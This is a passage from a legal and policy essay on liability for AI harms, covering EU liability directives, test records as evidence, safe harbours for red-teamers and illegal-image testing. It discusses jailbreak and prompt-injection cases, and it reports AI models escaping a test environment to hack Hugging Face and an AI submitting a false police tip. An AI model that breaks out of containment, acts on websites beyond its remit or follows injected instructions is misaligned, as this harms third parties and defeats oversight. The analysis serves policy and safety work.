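In the United States, a criminal's part in the harm can reduce or eliminate what the developer owes. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce a company's liability to the victim. If a court values the neighbour's losses at €200,000, he can collect the full amount from the developer, even if his attacker deserves most of the blame. The developer may then try to recover money from the attacker.

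The rule applies only if the defect was one of the causes of the harm. The directive does not define causation, so a national court might decide that the man's choice to attack his neighbour broke the causal link. The court could justify that more easily in case A than after a prompt injection, which is closer to the example in the recital on this rule, where a third party exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability.

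The victim's own fault can reduce the damages, for instance if the woman had carelessly ignored an update that would have stopped the thief's message. The assistant's terms of service cannot limit the company's liability, so if the attack had deleted her photos, a clause excluding liability for lost data would not protect the company.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that if a company had disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a further presumption that would sometimes have let a court infer the causal link once the claimant had established fault. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on October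 6, 2025, because it saw no prospect of agreement between the Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

The withdrawal mainly affects people and companies whose losses the product liability directive does not cover. They have to rely on national law without those presumptions, and national laws differ. French law in principle compensates any loss caused by somebody's fault, while German law compensates purely financial loss much less readily. The proposal would not have removed that difference, because it made fault easier to prove without adding new kinds of compensable harm. It would also have given the woman in case B limited help with evidence, since its disclosure rule applied to high-risk systems and an ordinary email assistant is not one.

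Some members of the European Parliament want to revive AI liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the gaps with Brando Benifei, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to one AI product. But *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the parties that usually support the Commission's president disagreed about bringing such rules back. If a new proposal only eased the burden of proof, national law would still govern the loss of the €5,000 that an assistant paid to a thief.

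## Can a duty to test discourage testing or create new legal risks?

In case A, where a man jailbroke a chatbot and injured his neighbour, the neighbour's lawyer will ask what the developer's own tests found. If testers reported the jailbreak before release and the company did nothing, their report may be the neighbour's best evidence. Without testing there would be no such report, so a developer could conclude that it is safer not to test.

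### Test results as evidence

During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, including test results and internal messages. If a company deliberately destroys them once it expects a lawsuit, the judge may let jurors assume the documents would have hurt its case.

Confidential legal advice is privileged, so the other side in a lawsuit cannot demand it, and documents prepared for a lawsuit get similar protection. A developer might therefore ask its lawyers to commission its adversarial tests, but this probably won't protect routine testing. After a hacker took data on about 100 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired a security company to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. A developer that tests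 every model before release is in a similar position, especially if the law requires the tests. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees, which counted against it. A developer that restricts its test results tightly enough to satisfy a judge could end up keeping them from the engineers who need them.

Test results can also increase the damages. American courts may award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant. In California, punitive damages can require clear and convincing evidence that the company consciously disregarded people's safety. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable in rear collisions, but the company sold the car without making inexpensive fixes. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for a boy who was severely burned. A developer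 that never tested its model could hardly have consciously disregarded a particular jailbreak, though a jury might find that it deliberately avoided learning about the danger.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a fix made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. Without this rule, companies might leave dangers in place for fear of seeming to admit fault. If the developer improved its filter a month after the assault, the neighbour could not use the new filter to prove that the old one was defective. He could still use it to show that a better filter was possible, if the developer denied that.

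California's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability claims, so it may give OpenAI less protection in the lawsuits in San Francisco state court. Neither version covers tests that a developer ran before the injury. Many federal courts also admit the results of investigations done after the injury, because they do not count finding a fault as fixing it.

### Is it safer not to look?

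Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people best placed to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to look for it. The counterargument is that failing to look can be negligent, and that product liability law treats a company as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. Whether these rules are enough to make developers test depends on how often victims can prove their claims.

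Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model has a serious weakness. Looking for it would cost $1 million, fixing it would cost $10 million, and leaving it in place would cause $30 million in injuries. Testing, and fixing the weakness if it exists, has an expected cost of $3 million and prevents $6 million in expected injuries, so a reasonable developer would do it. A developer that doesn't test saves the $3 million but may have to pay damages. If victims could prove their case a third of the time, it would expect to pay $2 million, so not testing would be cheaper. If they could prove it two-thirds of the time, it would expect to pay $4 million, so testing would be cheaper. Testing and then ignoring the result is the worst choice. Its expected cost could be $7 million even before punitive damages, because victims would be able to prove their case with the developer's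 own records.

When a jailbreak causes harm, victims may often be able to prove what a missing test would have found by having an expert run it later on a saved copy of the model. If the model was as cheap to break as Grok 4.5 was in FAR.AI's tests, its developer would struggle to explain why it had skipped the test. Rane's worry is more serious for expensive tests of rare dangers, where an expert may be unable to show what months of work by a large team would have revealed.

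Serious testing of a capable model nearly always finds weaknesses, so even a careful developer will have some awkward records. Its best protection is to write down how dangerous it thought each weakness was, how many legitimate requests a fix would have blocked, and when it planned to make the fix. A jury that applies something like the Hand formula can accept a reasonable decision to release a model with a known minor weakness, but it is much less likely to excuse a developer that did not respond to a warning.

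A statutory duty to test makes ignorance less useful to developers, because officials can penalise a developer that has no results to show. But it also gives developers a reason to test badly, since a weak testing team will produce a reassuring report. Rane would reward thorough testing instead. Courts would presume that a developer should not offer AI for uses where its decisions could seriously harm people. The developer could rebut this presumption by, for example, showing that independent testers had examined a representative sample of real uses. This is a better incentive than making all test results privileged, which would encourage testing but deprive injured people of evidence.

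### When the test is itself a crime

Some tests are illegal even when the tester has good motives. To find out directly whether a model will make child sexual abuse images, a tester has to request one, and will have created an illegal image if the safeguards fail. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that most companies have therefore used indirect methods. For instance, a company could test whether its model refuses to make sexual images of adults, but the result might not apply to images of children.

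This is hard to reconcile with the EU's new ban on AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against such images. A company must be able to show that its safeguards work, but criminal law may forbid the most direct way of checking them.

The UK has gone furthest towards a solution. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for authorised people who test whether a technology can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it and withdraw it. Testers who broke the conditions could face fines. AISI expects the government to authorise a few organisations. These could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to the government's *New law to tackle AI child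 abuse images at source*.

The government has had the power to create this defence since June 29, 2026, but does not appear to have made the necessary regulations yet. Until it does, a British company that runs these tests risks prosecution. The scheme would also permit testing without requiring it. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC wants testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

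Testing for fake nude pictures of adults is easier, because a company can pay consenting adults to let it use their photographs. British law now gives companies a reason to test. Since June it has been a crime to make or supply a tool for producing such pictures, if a reasonable person would think that was its purpose. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent, which would be hard if it had not tested its safeguards.

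The United States has no federal equivalent of the British testing power. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Arkansas and some other states make an exception for adversarial testing in their laws, but these exceptions do not protect against federal prosecution. Stanford University researcher Riana Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a narrow safe harbour for companies that test responsibly. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a similar protection for good-faith work to prevent abuse images.

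A pending Senate bill would give developers conditional immunity from civil suits when they search their training data for abuse images and remove them, according to Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, which lists no progress since July 2025. But screening the data would not show whether the finished model can produce new abuse images.

Pfefferkorn's proposal seems right, provided it covers only approved testers who work under secure conditions and destroy what they make. An exception for anyone who claimed to be testing would give offenders an easy excuse.

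### Outside researchers

Most AI companies' terms of service forbid users to bypass safeguards. An independent researcher who does so may lose her account, and the company could sue her for breach of contract. She may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so breaking a website's rules is probably not a federal crime by itself. Her legal risk is greater if the company bans her and she continues through a new account.

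In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. Pfefferkorn cites this policy as a precedent for protecting AI testers, Newser reports. But the department can change the policy without a vote in Congress, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It may also not cover much AI research, because getting a chatbot to give violent advice is not obviously a test of computer security.

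*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbour, they would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules on disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. To stop criminals from posing as researchers, a university or other trusted body could vet applicants, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals from suspended users.

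The technical safe harbour may matter more in practice, since companies suspend accounts far more often than they sue. It is also harder to provide, because a company's monitoring system cannot easily distinguish a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's. Vetting researchers in advance would have shown that the man in case A was lying if he had later claimed to be doing research.

Companies have adopted parts of this. Many promise not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws, and companies such as Anthropic invite outsiders to attempt certain jailbreaks through bounty programs. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have also agreed not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the rules. These measures don't cover a researcher who studies a harm outside the bounties and has no agreement with the company. A company also can't give permission on behalf of its customers.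 In case B, a thief used an email to trick a woman's AI assistant into sending him her files. A researcher may be free to try the same trick on his own assistant, but he would need the woman's permission to try it on hers.

### Harm caused by the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the models were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour.

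*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, credited OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI tightened the security of its testing, which it said would slow its research. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports in August. However, Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

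On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

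These incidents are unlikely to lead to convictions under current American law. Hacking offences generally require intent, and nobody at either company seems to have intended the actions. A negligence claim is more plausible, because a company that tests dangerous abilities must take reasonable care to contain the test. No criminal intervened between the company's conduct and the harm, and California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from arguing that the AI acted by itself. But Hugging Face's main loss may have been the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, which a court could treat as purely financial harm. Negligence law often does not cover such harm.

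The argument for strict liability is also stronger here than in cases of misuse, because courts distinguish sellers of dangerous things from users, and a developer that runs a hacking test is itself using the model, rather like a firm that sets off explosives. A judge would still have to decide whether such tests remain highly dangerous even when the company takes reasonable care. If a secure test environment makes escape very unlikely, the comparison with explosives is weak.

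The early warnings could matter in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, because they may show that the company should have foreseen the attack. By publishing its findings, OpenAI gave the state more to quote, but the state could have subpoenaed the same information. Punishing OpenAI for its candour could discourage other developers from being open. If the court finds OpenAI liable, it should take the company's cooperation into account when it sets any penalty.

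The EU's Code expects companies to measure what a model can do without its safeguards, but that is when a test is most likely to hurt someone. A duty to test dangerous abilities should therefore come with a duty to isolate the test, monitor it and tell anyone it affects. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced after the attack, would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

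### Reporting, sharing and accreditation

Aviation offers a model for reporting problems without fear. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. In medicine, a 2005 federal law keeps certain analyses of errors out of court when hospitals send them to a patient safety organisation, but patients can still obtain their medical records.

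A similar law for AI could keep a developer's report to the government out of court, while leaving the original test results and conversation logs available to claimants. The protection should lapse if the developer fails to deal with the problem within a reasonable time. Otherwise, a developer could report a serious jailbreak, leave it unfixed and still keep the report from the jury. Employees who report dangers also need protection. SB 53 already forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers.

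Sharing results would help because the same attack often works on several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a system for sending reports to every affected company. Developers would also benefit less from ignorance, since one that had received a report could not claim that it knew nothing. But a collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals, so developers should receive the details first, and the public should get them only after the flaw is fixed or a set deadline passes.

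Accredited testers could reassure courts and the public that a company had not chosen an easy examiner. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would have to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition rules out a bonus for a clean report, but evaluators would still have an incentive to please developers who might hire them again. A regulator could remove that incentive by assigning evaluators to companies and collecting the fees itself. OpenAI has also asked Congress for independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release,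 according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026).

Accreditation could give testers the legal protection they lack, including permission to test for illegal images under supervision, without giving the developers that pass immunity from lawsuits. Testers would also need a right of access to models, which Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, though the administration later withdrew the request.
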